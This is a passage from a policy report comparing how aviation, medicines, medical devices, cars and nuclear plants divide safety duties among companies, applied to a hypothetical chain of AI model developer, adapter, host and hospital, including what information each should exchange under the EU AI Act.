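This separates two claims that are easy to confuse when the product is an AI model. Host C could truthfully certify that it is running exactly the model adapter B delivered, even though nobody has shown that this model misses at most 2% of emergencies. Hospital D needs assurance on both points, but C can vouch only for the first.

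### When someone else changes the design

The arrangement covers companies that make a part as designed. Companies that change another company's design follow a different procedure, for example to install a satellite antenna on an airliner they neither designed nor built.

The aircraft's original designer holds a *type certificate*, the authority's approval of the whole design. Under the US rules in the eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, anyone else who makes a major change to that design must apply for a *supplemental type certificate*, unless the change is so extensive that it needs a new type certificate. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR Ch. I (1–1–24 Edition)* (2024), the supplemental certificate consists of the original type certificate and the approval of the change, so it builds on the first designer's approval without replacing it.

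The applicant must show the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the altered product meets the applicable requirements, according to the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates*. Proving the quality of the antenna is not enough, because an excellent antenna could still weaken the fuselage or interfere with the radio.

An applicant can sometimes get a design change approved without the original designer's involvement. Under EU rules 21.A.113 and 21.A.115, the applicant may rely on its own information about the aircraft or on an arrangement with the original designer, which holds the type certificate. With an arrangement, the designer must have no technical objection to the change and must agree to collaborate on keeping the changed aircraft safe. An unwilling designer can therefore withhold its data, but it can't block a change that the applicant can justify alone.

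Once the company that made the change has the certificate, it is a designer in its own right. Rule 21.A.4 then requires it to collaborate with whoever manufactures the antenna installation.

### Hosting as production, fine-tuning as redesign

Hosting resembles production because C's job is to reproduce B's approved model on its own computers without altering how it behaves. Under an arrangement like EASA's, B would send C the weights, the chat template, the approved settings and any later corrections. C would write the software configuration that runs the model on its machines, keep a record of each version it served, and help B investigate failures. A named person at C would sign a release before a new version reached D.

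It is difficult to decide which choices C may make alone. A compression recipe belongs in B's design data, even though quantisation looks like a manufacturing matter because the host does it to save memory. The recipe itself was at fault in most of the broken files that Patodiya rebuilt. C should therefore treat any other recipe as a deviation that needs B's approval.

B could also use an equivalent of direct delivery authorisation, allowing C to offer the model to other hospitals on condition that C keeps a list of them. If B later found that the model misreads descriptions of strokes, it could warn every hospital using it, even though it had no contract with most of them.

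Fine-tuning fits the supplemental type certificate much better, because B deliberately changes what the model does. Developer A would remain answerable for the original model, while B would have to show that the altered model still has its safety properties. Showing that the training examples were accurate would not be enough, just as showing that an antenna works is not enough.

In the hospital's chain, then, A is the original designer, B is the designer of the change, and C produces B's version. C needs an arrangement with B but not with A, as long as B can get answers from A when the base model is at fault.

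An organisation's role depends on whether it is free to change the model's behaviour, and the name of its business is a poor guide to that. If A chose the training examples and method, and B only ran the training, B would be closer to a producer. If C, a host, added its own system prompt to the model, it would be making a design change.

The boundary between major and minor changes is harder to apply to fine-tuning. Aviation reserves the supplemental certificate for major changes. Engineers can often work out which parts of an aircraft a change will affect, so the EU rules concentrate on the change and those areas. Nobody can yet reliably identify what fine-tuning will affect, since even 100 harmless examples undid most of the refusals of Guo and colleagues' model. The amount and subject of the training would therefore be bad criteria for a minor change, and B would have to test the model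 before classifying the change.

How well B can manage without A also depends on how B got the model. Even with open weights, B would lack A's training data and unpublished test results. If the model ran on A's servers, B would need A's cooperation throughout.

An aviation producer signs the arrangement because it can't get its approval otherwise. A company generally needs no such approval to host or fine-tune a language model, so B and C would need another reason to sign, such as a customer that refuses to buy without an arrangement. A small hospital probably couldn't insist on one, but a national health service might.

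### The missing specification

The most serious objection to the comparison is that nobody can write the equivalent of an engineering drawing for a language model. A bracket's drawing gives every dimension and how far each may vary, so an inspector can check the bracket against it. A model's weights determine every calculation it performs, but no engineer can read them and predict how the model will respond to a patient who writes "my arm feels strange". Developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but these are far too general to settle whether each possible reply conforms.

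Checking that a copy matches the original is easier for models than for aircraft parts. Two copies of a model can be identical bit for bit, as two brackets never are, and a computer can confirm this with little computation. Checking that the design itself is sound is much harder for models. A bracket that matches an approved drawing is backed by the engineering behind that drawing, including calculations of the loads it can bear, while an identical copy of a model is backed only by whatever testing someone did on the original.

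*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a US regulator approve the most capable AI models much as the FAA certifies aircraft types, and it faces the same problem. During training, the regulator would specify individual requirements for deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. The paper lists five major challenges, including writing a list of requirements that is "demonstrable, specific, and comprehensive" and designing reliable experiments.

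It also cites aviation's safety record. US commercial aviation had two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. A collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, but the long-term record is still very good. That record is weak evidence for this particular arrangement, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also protect passengers.

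One reply to the objection is that an arrangement doesn't have to specify the whole model. A, B, C and D could agree on a short list of safety properties, each with its own test. The list would include the 2% limit on missed emergencies. It should also include a limit on false alarms, because a model that forwarded every message to a nurse would never miss an emergency but would soon overwhelm the nurses. The parties could also require that the model's assessment of urgency stay the same when only the patient's age or gender changes.

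In its answers to questions from design organisations, EASA describes "vendor items", which one company designs and makes and another builds into its own design, possibly without knowing the details of the items' design. The buyer sets a technical specification, verifies that the item meets it, and has a contract that requires each side to tell the other about changes. A hospital could treat an AI model in almost exactly this way.

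But EASA considers the approach feasible only for low-risk items. It would suit a model that drafts appointment reminders far better than one that decides which messages a nurse sees. For the hospital's model, aviation's standard would require more knowledge of the design than anyone currently has, so the precedent weakens the reply as much as it supports it.

I would still rather see the short list than nothing, but that is not a reason to overstate it.

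The list would make a named organisation answerable for a few important failures, which D cannot count on today. It would not cover failures that nobody thought of. The hospital's model could pass all three tests and still give a patient a dangerous answer about mixing two medicines. The general benchmark that failed to detect discrimination by Seth and colleagues' loan assistant had the same kind of gap.

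A release certificate for a model would also have to cover less than EASA Form 1, on which the signatory certifies that a part conforms and is safe to operate. C's signatory could honestly certify only that a given version passed a given set of tests on a given date. The duty to help with problems in service would then matter even more than it does in aviation, because it is how tests for new failures would get added. If D's nurses noticed bad advice about medicines, D would report it, B would write a test for it, and later versions would have to pass that test.

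### The Alaska Airlines door plug

The system can fail even when the drawings are complete. On January 5, 2024, a *door plug* blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as the plane climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where an exit door could go. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

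The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report on the accident, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, in 2025. The accident happened under US rules, and Boeing was both the aircraft's designer and its final producer, so it is not a direct test of the European arrangement. But it involved the same elements: a handover between companies, a dispute about nonconforming work, and a loss of configuration control.

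Neither the design nor the plug's original installation was at fault. Boeing's supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, delivered the fuselage with the plug built to the drawings and its four securing bolts in place. At its factory in Renton, Washington, Boeing then found five faulty rivets beside the plug, and Spirit's staff had to replace them.

A contract mechanic confused the aircraft with another one and recorded the rivets as replaced when they weren't. On September 8, 2023, Spirit declared the damage acceptable, but Boeing overruled it three days later. Replacing the rivets required opening the plug, which meant removing the bolts. On September 17, someone wrote in Boeing's work tracker that a removal record had to be written before any removal.

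A *removal record* documents that someone has disturbed an installation that had already passed inspection, and lists the steps for restoring it and the inspections that must follow. Someone opened the plug the next morning without creating a removal record. The only member of the door team with experience opening plugs was on leave, and nobody the investigators spoke to said they knew who had opened it.

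On the evening of September 19, when no member of the door team was on duty, someone closed the plug without the bolts. A photograph employees exchanged that evening shows the empty bolt positions. The next day, a quality inspector checked that the recorded steps for the rivets were complete, without looking at the aircraft, and signed off the work in that area. With no removal record, she had no indication that anyone had opened the plug. Insulation and wall panels hid the missing bolts, and over later flights the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch until it came free.

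Boeing had a written procedure that would have prevented this. It was more than 50 pages long, and more of its text covered when a removal record was unnecessary than when to create one. Boeing substantively revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023, the procedure was involved in 16 regulatory compliance issues, nine of which Boeing disclosed itself. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrections each time, but the problems continued. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that the FAA's ineffective surveillance contributed.

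An AI host could easily repeat this sequence. Suppose C's servers fail, and an engineer restores service with a more heavily compressed copy of the model but doesn't log the change. C's records would still list the approved version and show that it passed every test. Only a check of the running model would reveal the change, so an arrangement that relies on C's records alone would miss it.

A longer procedure would probably not have helped Boeing, whose staff already struggled with the existing one. After the accident, Boeing and Spirit designed two extra retention devices for the plug, which must be engaged before workers can install the wall panels. The design also attaches the bolts to cords, so that a removed bolt hangs in plain view. As of May 2025, the companies were still working towards certification. C could apply the same idea by configuring its servers to load only model files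 that B has approved, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on an engineer remembering to fill in a form.

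## Medicines, medical devices, cars and nuclear plants

Aviation's written arrangement applies when one company owns a finished design and another reproduces it. Other industries have rules for different situations. Drug companies hire contractors to make their products, and distributors alter medical devices that they didn't design. Carmakers buy components that suppliers designed without a particular car in mind, and nuclear plants install ordinary commercial parts in safety roles. Each of these situations has a counterpart in the hospital's chain.

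### Medicines: duties that no contract can transfer

A drug company, the "owner" in US guidance, often pays a contractor to mix, fill, package or test its product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that the two sign a *quality agreement*, which records who carries out each manufacturing task. The FDA's guidance, *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016), is not binding, but both companies must legally follow good manufacturing practice, the standard for making drugs. US law treats a drug made in breach of that standard as adulterated and bans its sale.

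The FDA advises the companies to keep the quality agreement separate from the commercial contract, which covers prices and liability. FDA inspectors may read the quality agreement. AI companies could easily copy this arrangement. Adapter B could show the hospital its quality agreement with host C without revealing what it pays for hosting.

Neither the owner nor the contractor can sign away its legal duties. The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical cases based on problems its investigators often find. In one, the agreement makes the owner responsible for maintaining the contractor's equipment. The owner neglects the equipment, seals leak, and the contractor keeps making an injectable drug with it. Both companies appear to be breaking the law, the contractor because it kept producing the drug and the owner because it failed to maintain the equipment and oversee the work.

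In another case, a contractor's production records omit the addition of reclaimed powder. The contractor replies that its records match what the quality agreement required, but the FDA does not accept this defence. Host C could make the same mistake if it kept every log that B requested but none of them recorded how C had compressed the model.

In aviation the producer can sign the release, but in medicine the owner makes the final decision. The contractor approves or rejects its own work, and then the owner's quality staff must decide whether the drug can go on sale, regardless of who tested it. In the EU, a named expert called the *qualified person* certifies each batch. Under this system, B itself would have to review C's results and approve a new version of the model before it went into the hospital, even if C had already signed for it.

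The agreement also sorts changes into those the contractor may make without telling the owner and those that need approval first. The FDA's list of changes to consider includes suppliers, equipment, test procedures and the other products that share a production line. But an owner can veto a change that is needed. In the FDA's last case, a contractor finds that the powders in a drug are separating and that only a redesign will fix it. The owner refuses, and the contractor continues with the flawed process, which puts the contractor in breach.

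Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that holding an organisation accountable makes sense only if it has both knowledge and control. In the powder case, the contractor had the knowledge but the owner had the control. An arrangement for AI should therefore let a host stop serving a model it has good reason to think unsafe, even if the adapter disagrees. It should also specify how the two will settle such disputes, as the FDA recommends for drugs.

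EU law goes further than the US guidance by requiring a written contract. Under *Article 12 Outsourced operations*, a contractor also needs written authorisation before it subcontracts any of the work. The European Commission's *Chapter 7 Outsourced Activities* (2012) adds that the company outsourcing the work should assess the subcontractor beforehand, have access to all the relevant records and be able to audit everyone involved. Companies owe these duties to regulators, and the chapter leaves it to other laws to set each company's liability to patients.

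The company that certifies a drug sometimes has no direct contract with the factory that makes it. According to the trade summary *EU-GMP Chapter 7*, the European Medicines Agency prefers direct contracts but accepts a chain of them in exceptional cases. The certifying company must then have access to every contract in the chain, assess in writing whether the arrangement works, and accept changes before anyone amends a contract. All the parties also need audits.

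This directly addresses the accountability horizon. If C rented its machines from a cloud company, B would be entitled to read that contract too. A large cloud company would probably refuse that request from a small adapter. Drug companies can insist on access because they can't lawfully outsource the work without it.

### The heparin contamination of 2007–2008

Heparin is a blood thinner made from pig intestines. In late 2007 and early 2008, patients in the United States, many of them on dialysis, had sudden reactions, including dangerous falls in blood pressure, after receiving heparin sold by Baxter. In April 2008 the FDA counted 81 reported deaths with such symptoms, although a report does not prove that the drug was the cause.

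Baxter was at the end of a long supply chain. Small workshops in China extracted crude heparin, and intermediaries collected and combined it. The Changzhou SPL plant purified it, and its American partner, Scientific Protein Laboratories, supplied Baxter. At some point before purification, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheaper substance that is a chemically altered form of a common joint supplement, entered the material. Someone probably added it deliberately to save money, but investigators never publicly established who.

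The standard tests did not detect the substance because it behaved like heparin in them. Scientists identified it only in March 2008, using more detailed chemical analysis. The FDA had also approved Changzhou SPL as a source without inspecting it, because the agency confused the plant with another that had a similar name. When inspectors visited in February 2008, they found weaknesses in how the plant checked its suppliers.

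A children's hospital in Missouri that used the drug gave the first warning, after noticing a cluster of reactions among its dialysis patients. Health officials then looked for similar cases elsewhere. Hospital D is equally well placed to notice failures, and an arrangement that relied only on tests before delivery would make no use of what it noticed.

A quality agreement between Baxter and its direct supplier might not have prevented this. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, an agreement need not describe the whole supply chain of every ingredient. The EU's conditions for subcontractors extend further down the supply chain, but an auditor who visited every workshop could still have missed a contaminant that passed the accepted tests. Similarly, if developer A trained a new version of its language model on poor medical data and that version still passed B's usual benchmark, B would have no reason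 to reject it.

Williams and colleagues point to a rule from the food industry that would help after such a failure. EU food businesses must be able to identify whom they bought a product from and whom they supplied. No business needs to know the whole chain, because a regulator can follow the records from one company to the next. If A, B and C each kept such records, an investigator could find every hospital using a faulty base model. The records would speed up a recall but would not detect the fault.

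### Medical devices: changing a product can make you its manufacturer

A medical device can change after its manufacturer sells it, as a model can. Article 16 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the EU's main law on medical devices, determines who is then responsible. As adopted, it gives the manufacturer's legal obligations to anyone who does one of the following:

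- sells the device under their own name, unless they are a distributor or importer with an agreement that keeps the original manufacturer responsible and names it on the label
- changes the device's intended purpose
- modifies the device in a way that may affect whether it complies with the rules.

Because of the word "may", nobody has to show that the modification made the device worse. Fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's refusals, so a similar rule for language models would cover almost all fine-tuning, and probably heavy compression by a host as well. Hospital D could also become a manufacturer without changing the weights, for instance by using its system prompt to turn a model for prescription questions into one that recommends doses.

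Someone who assembles or adapts a device for an individual patient without changing its purpose, such as a clinic fitting it to one person's body, does not become its manufacturer. A hospital could not easily rely on a similar exception for a system prompt, because the prompt changes the model's behaviour for every patient.

Translating the instructions or replacing the outer packaging doesn't count as a modification either, if the device stays in its original condition. A distributor that does this must still notify the manufacturer and the national authority at least 28 days before selling the device. It must also submit a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that authorities designate to assess devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping both requirements, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The European Parliament's public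 health committee adopted its position on the wider reform on December 3, 2026, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports, so the rules aren't final yet.

Article 16 is a good way to make sure somebody is responsible after a change, but it gives the new manufacturer no right to the old one's test data. B could inherit every duty for a model that only A understands. An AI rule based on the same principle would therefore need an accompanying arrangement for exchanging information.

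### Approving a range of changes in advance

A manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device may want to retrain it every few months. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety normally needs new authorisation from the FDA. Since December 2022, a statute has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

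The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. A description lists each planned change. A protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results that count as a pass, and how users will learn of the update. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same basic structure.

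In such a plan for the hospital's model, B might propose to retrain the model every three months on new messages from the same kind of patients, and to test each version on 1,000 emergency messages not used in training. If a new version missed 18, it would meet the 2% limit, and B could release it if it also passed the plan's other tests. If it missed 25, B could not release it under the plan. B could not then lower the standard, because changing the plan generally needs new authorisation.

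The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data, accepting images from a new make of scanner, or improving performance for a particular group of patients. The agency will also consider updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on them. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell.

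Repeated small changes could still add up to a large one. Many US devices reach the market after their manufacturers show they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. The statute, as published by govinfo, allows a manufacturer to compare a new device only with the version the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. The manufacturer can use a modified version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. An AI arrangement should copy this rule, because if B compared each retrained model only with the previous one, the error rate could rise from 1% to 3% without any single step looking serious.

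The EU may adopt a similar system. Under the Commission's proposal, a manufacturer and its notified body could agree on a plan for specific changes, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*.

Such a plan works only if the device has a stable purpose. By law, every change in the plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA needs to know that use to judge which results are good enough. B can say what the hospital's model is for, but A could not write an equivalent plan for a model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions, except for a few properties that matter in every use. B's plan also couldn't cover a new base model from A, because B would not know in advance what A would change.

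### Cars: components designed on assumptions

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It is voluntary, though carmakers commonly require their suppliers to follow it. When a customer and a supplier develop such a system together, the standard requires a *development interface agreement*. It names a safety manager on each side, divides the safety work between them, and lists the documents they will exchange. For example, a brake supplier might agree to analyse how its controller can fail, while the carmaker tests the controller in the finished car.

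The agreement applies from the development stage, unlike aviation's arrangement for producing a design that already exists. It would suit A and B well if they worked together on a medical model from the beginning. Before B spent any money on fine-tuning, they could decide who would test for missed emergencies.

Usually, though, A has never heard of the hospital. Car suppliers have a similar problem when they design parts such as microchips before they know which cars will use them. ISO 26262 calls such a part a *safety element out of context* and handles it as follows.

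1. The supplier makes assumptions about the vehicle and about what the part will have to do. It might assume that another component will check the chip's output and shut the system down if the chip fails.
2. It designs and tests the part to meet the safety requirements that follow from those assumptions.
3. It gives the customer the assumptions with the part, usually in a safety manual.
4. The customer checks each assumption against the actual vehicle. If one is false, somebody must change the vehicle or the part and assess what else the change affects.

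This is the closest match to a general-purpose model in any of the four industries, because the supplier does not need to know the final use. A could state that it had tested its model on English messages from adults in standard medical wording, and that it assumed a person would review any urgent decision. B would then see that the hospital's patients include teenagers, that many write in everyday language, and that nobody reviews a message unless the model forwards it. Each mismatch would need a new test or a change to the service. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, everyday wording alone changed some urgency judgements, so this check could find a real fault.

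However, a chip has a limited function, and its designers can list most of what its safety depends on. A's engineers may not know that their model's judgement depends on a patient's spelling, so they could not disclose it. The method would still expose the assumptions A knows about, which B often has to guess because developers' documentation is general.

### Nuclear plants: reporting defects and testing ordinary parts

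Under US nuclear rules, suppliers have a duty to report, as do the companies that run the plants. The duty, set out in Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (as of 2025), covers *basic components*, broadly the parts and services that a plant needs to shut down safely or prevent a dangerous release of radiation.

A company that discovers a deviation in a basic component generally has 60 days to evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an interim report. Once the evaluation confirms a defect, staff have five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, who must notify the NRC within two days and follow up in writing within 30 days. An officer who knowingly fails to do so can personally face a civil penalty.

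A supplier often can't tell whether a deviation is dangerous, because that depends on where the plant installed the part. The supplier must then tell its customers within five working days of realising that it can't tell, so that they can do the evaluation. A would be in this position if it discovered that its model misreads indirect descriptions of pain. The flaw might be harmless in a tool that summarises meetings and deadly in hospital D. Under a rule like Part 21, A would have to pass the information on without first working out who might be hurt.

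Plants also need parts whose makers have no nuclear quality programme. A plant or a specialist company can accept an ordinary commercial part for a safety role through *commercial-grade dedication*. It identifies the part's *critical characteristics*, the properties the safety function depends on, and verifies them by inspection, testing or analysis. For a relay, these might include its materials, its switching time and its ability to work during an earthquake. The plant or company can also survey the manufacturer, watch production or study the part's past performance.

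The company that dedicates the part also takes on the duty to report its defects, while the original manufacturer stays exempt as long as it sells the part as an ordinary commercial product. Dedication is attractive for AI because it needs little or no cooperation from the developer. B could take A's general-purpose model, list the properties that the hospital's patients depend on, test them and become answerable for the result, even if A refused to sign anything.

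Being able to copy model weights exactly also reduces repeat testing. A relay from next year's batch may differ from the one that passed, so the company has to keep checking new deliveries. If B holds a fixed copy of the weights, C can run identical copies without B repeating the whole test, although C's settings and software would still need checking. This advantage is lost if the model runs on A's servers and A can update it.

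But for power plants, the nuclear rule excludes a part from dedication if its quality depends on inspections during design and manufacture and nobody can verify a critical characteristic afterwards. A language model seems close to this description, because tests cover only a sample of messages and nobody can read the rest of its behaviour from the weights. Under this rule, the hospital's model would probably be ineligible for a role in which a missed emergency could kill someone, unless a second safeguard caught what the model missed.

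### The four systems compared

The table sets out the usual position under each system. In medicine and cars, many of the details depend on what the companies agree.

| | Medicines | Medical devices | Cars | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a change? | The owner, for changes the agreement reserves to it, and the regulator for some | The manufacturer, with a regulator or notified body for significant changes | Customer and supplier, after assessing its effects | Normally the organisation responsible for the original design |
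| What records pass between companies? | Production records, test results and reports on deviations | Notices of repackaging and of the manufacturer's safety corrections | Safety requirements, analyses, test results and assumptions | Purchase orders that invoke Part 21, quality records and notices of deviations |
| Who decides on a failed product? | The contractor for its own work, then the owner | The manufacturer, including anyone who has become one | Whoever the companies' agreement names, with the carmaker responsible for the vehicle | The company whose quality programme covers the part |
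| Who reports defects to the authorities? | Mainly the owner, after the contractor informs it | The manufacturer | In the US, makers of vehicles and of equipment | Suppliers, dedicating companies and plant operators |
| Who audits? | The owner, with inspections by the regulator | A notified body for most higher-risk devices in the EU, and the FDA in the US | The customer or an independent assessor | The purchaser, with inspections by the NRC |

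The car column differs from the others because ISO 26262 is a private standard. The duty to report defects to the US government comes from separate vehicle safety law. In the other three industries, regulators enforce at least part of the division of work, and a company that ignores it can lose the right to sell.

### What carries over to a general-purpose model

Rules carry over easily to AI models if they concern what companies do rather than how a product performs. Medicine's ban on contracting out of legal duties, its controls on subcontractors and its right to audit would all work for a model with any number of uses, because they only require the parties to know who did what. Batch release is harder to transfer because quality staff compare the drug with a specification. B can do this for the hospital's model, but A has no single specification for everything its customers might do.

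The rule that a modifier becomes the manufacturer can also apply to a general-purpose model, if the trigger is a change that may affect a stated safety property. A trigger based on intended purpose is weaker, because a developer that advertises a model for almost any task leaves very few uses that would count as a change of purpose. Reed and colleagues describe a further difficulty with AI agents, whose users set a goal and let the system choose the means. An agent could keep the same purpose and still start doing things that nobody had tested.

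Nuclear defect reporting transfers better to AI than dedication does, because a supplier can report a flaw without knowing how its customers use the product, whereas dedication begins with a defined safety function. Predetermined change plans have the same limitation as dedication. B and D could use both dedication and change plans for the hospital's model, while A could supply a list of assumptions and promptly report faults. B would then do most of the testing, which is reasonable only if it has the money and skill.

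Williams and colleagues drew their own lessons for AI from medicines, aviation, chemicals and food, and most of those lessons support this division. They suggest that developers give safe operating limits to those who modify their models, just as makers of food additives must give directions for use. This resembles the car industry's list of assumptions. They also recommend reserving the strictest checks for major changes, as aviation does, although B would have to test its model to find out whether its change was major.

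Williams and colleagues compare adapters with generic drug manufacturers, which must show that their drug is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, form and strength. They suggest that an adapter might similarly have to show that a modified model meets the original's safety benchmarks or an agreed standard. Matching the original is a sensible test for C, which is supposed to reproduce B's model. It could be the wrong test for B, because A's model may never have been good enough to sort a hospital's messages, and an equivalent model would miss just as many emergencies. B needs to meet an agreed standard instead, such as the 2% limit.

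The rules for chemical suppliers are another precedent, relevant to how A chooses its customers. Under EU law, companies that sell certain ingredients for explosives must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers might vet those who want to modify their models significantly. The check would mainly be meant to prevent misuse, but A would also learn that a hospital supplier was about to rely on its model, and whom to contact when it found a fault. A could vet customers who modify the model on its own servers, but not people who modify weights that anyone can download.

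## What information the developer and the operator must exchange

Adapter B needs to know how developer A tested a safety property in order to protect it, and A needs to know who relies on its model so that it can warn them about faults. The EU's AI Act requires developers to send adapters some of the information they need, but these rules omit the most useful part, the tests behind each safety claim. They also give developers no right to receive information from adapters.

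### What the adapter needs from the developer

The operator first needs to know what the developer built and tested the model for. A stated purpose like "answering questions" is too broad to help. The developer should also list its assumptions, as car suppliers do in a safety manual. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "safety card" with tick boxes for such assumptions, for example that others will fine-tune the model or that nobody will monitor its use.

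For each safety claim, B needs the score and the details of the test behind it: the exact prompts, the number of messages, the rule for judging a reply, the model version, the settings and the date. The number of messages matters because a small test is weak evidence. A model that misses 5% of emergencies would still catch every one in a test of 50 emergency messages about one time in 13. The judging rule matters because a poor judge distorts the score, as the AI judge did in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests.

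The prompts are the most valuable item because B can use them to check A's score and to run the same test before and after fine-tuning, which shows what its own training changed. B also needs to know whether A's training data contained the test messages, since a model may do well on messages it was trained on and badly on new ones.

A has to describe known failures specifically enough for B to act on them. If A reports that the model misses 7% of emergencies in which patients describe pain indirectly, B can add such messages to its training examples and tests. A warning that the model may give inaccurate medical information is too vague for that. A should also list what it never tested, or B may assume that teenagers' messages cause no problems because A did not mention them.

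The developer must specify the chat template, temperature, compression and any system prompt it used in its own tests. Patodiya found that the wrong chat template can severely degrade a model's performance.

A must also state which changes void its claims. Chae and colleagues take the strict position that a card's claims cover only the exact release it describes, and that anyone who fine-tunes the model must update or replace the card with new tests. They are right, because fine-tuning affects safety unpredictably. B can still use A's results as a baseline for comparison after fine-tuning. For smaller changes, A can often be more helpful. For instance, it could report that an 8-bit version missed no more emergencies than the original and that A never tested a 4-bit version.

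B also needs notice before A changes or withdraws a version, and a warning when A discovers a fault. Three months' notice, like OpenAI's, may be long enough to test a replacement, but B would need to know much sooner if A found that the model overlooks strokes.

### What the developer needs back

The developer needs to know what the operator uses the model for, because a supplier often cannot judge how serious a flaw is without knowing where its customers use the product. Nuclear suppliers have the same difficulty with ordinary deviations. If the developer learns that its model misreads indirect descriptions of pain, a record of what each operator uses the model for would let it find the medical customers and call them first.

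A also needs a description of the fine-tuning data, but not the data itself. The description should cover where the examples came from, how many there are, who wrote or checked the answers, and which patients and languages they represent. With this, A might recognise a problem that B missed, such as a public set of medical answers with a poor safety record. A could also check whether B trained on messages from A's test, which would make B's later score on that test meaningless.

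An operator's test results are useful to the developer mainly when combined with other operators' results. If one operator's fine-tuned model gets worse at recognising emergencies, that operator will probably blame its own data. If ten operators report the same decline after upgrading to the same version of the base model, the developer has good reason to suspect the base model.

Finally, A needs a contact who will act on a warning. A job title with a monitored phone number is better than a person's name, because people change jobs.

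If every operator that adapts a model filled in the same short form, the developer could store the forms and search them when it found a fault. It would not have to study each one, which would be impossible with thousands of customers. A developer that releases open weights can't make anyone fill in the form, but it could promise fault warnings to operators that do. That would be a fair exchange for those operators, which otherwise have to keep checking the developer's website.

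### The list for the hospital's model

The table shows what A and B might send each other. All the figures are invented.

| Direction | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | Intended use | Answering questions and sorting text in English, with a person reviewing urgent decisions |
| A to B | Safety test | Missed 9 of 600 emergency messages (1.5%), all from adults and in standard medical wording; prompts and judging rule attached |
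| A to B | Known failures | Missed 14 of 200 emergency messages that described pain indirectly (7%); no test of teenagers' messages |
| A to B | Required settings | A's chat template, temperature 0, at least 8 bits per weight |
| A to B | Changes that void the claims | Any fine-tuning, another template or heavier compression |
| A to B | Notice | 90 days before a change or withdrawal; five working days after finding a fault that could hide emergencies |
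| B to A | Purpose | Answering hospital patients and passing emergencies to a nurse; nobody reads the messages that the model does not pass on |
| B to A | Fine-tuning data | 8,000 past messages from patients aged 13 and over, including 400 emergencies, all labelled by nurses |
| B to A | Test results | Missed 18 of 1,000 emergency messages (1.8%), including 9 of the 150 that described pain indirectly (6%) |
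| B to A | Contact | The on-call safety engineer, reachable at night and at weekends |

Comparing the entries reveals two problems. Company A assumed that a person would review urgent decisions, but at hospital D nobody sees a message unless the model forwards it. Company B's model meets the 2% limit overall but still misses about 6% of the emergencies that patients describe indirectly, so fine-tuning has hardly reduced the weakness A reported. Neither company would have noticed this second problem from the overall score.

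B has to pass the required settings and the compression limit from the list to host C, and the known failures to D so that D's nurses can watch for them.

### What EU law makes developers hand over

*Article 53* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give information to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, which the Act calls *downstream providers*. B would normally be one, because it turns A's model into a service for hospitals. C probably would not be, because it only runs the model. D would depend on the information B passed on.

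According to the European Commission's *Annex XII*, the information must include at least:

- the tasks the model is for, and the kinds of AI system it can become part of
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and the methods of distribution
- how the model works with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions
- the architecture and the number of parameters, another name for weights
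- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the instructions, infrastructure and tools a company needs to integrate the model
- the type and source of the data for training, testing and validation, and how the developer curated it.

The list in Annex XII omits test scores, known failures and notice of updates. But Article 53 also requires the information to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to enable them to comply with the Act. A developer that sent B only the listed items could therefore fall short of its duty. B could cite this requirement to ask for A's emergency test, although A could still withhold trade secrets.

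A separate annex, Annex XI, sets the minimum contents of the file that developers keep for regulators (the EU's AI Office and national authorities). Many developers follow the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that the European Commission accepts as a voluntary way to show compliance. Its *Model Documentation Form* combines both annexes and marks who may see each item. The table compares the main entries.

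| Subject | Available to regulators | Available to adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, versions, and evidence that a copy is authentic, such as a digital fingerprint | Name and versions |
| Size | Exact number of parameters for the AI Office, a range for national authorities | A range, such as 5 to 15 billion |
| Training data | Type, source, curation, amount, subjects, regions and languages, how the developer obtained it, and checks for bias and unsuitable material | Type, source and curation |
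| Training process | Main steps, what the developer optimised the model for, and the reasons for key choices | Nothing |
| Computing power and energy | Amounts and how the developer measured them | Nothing |
| Integration | Nothing on hardware, software or tools | Required hardware, software and tools |

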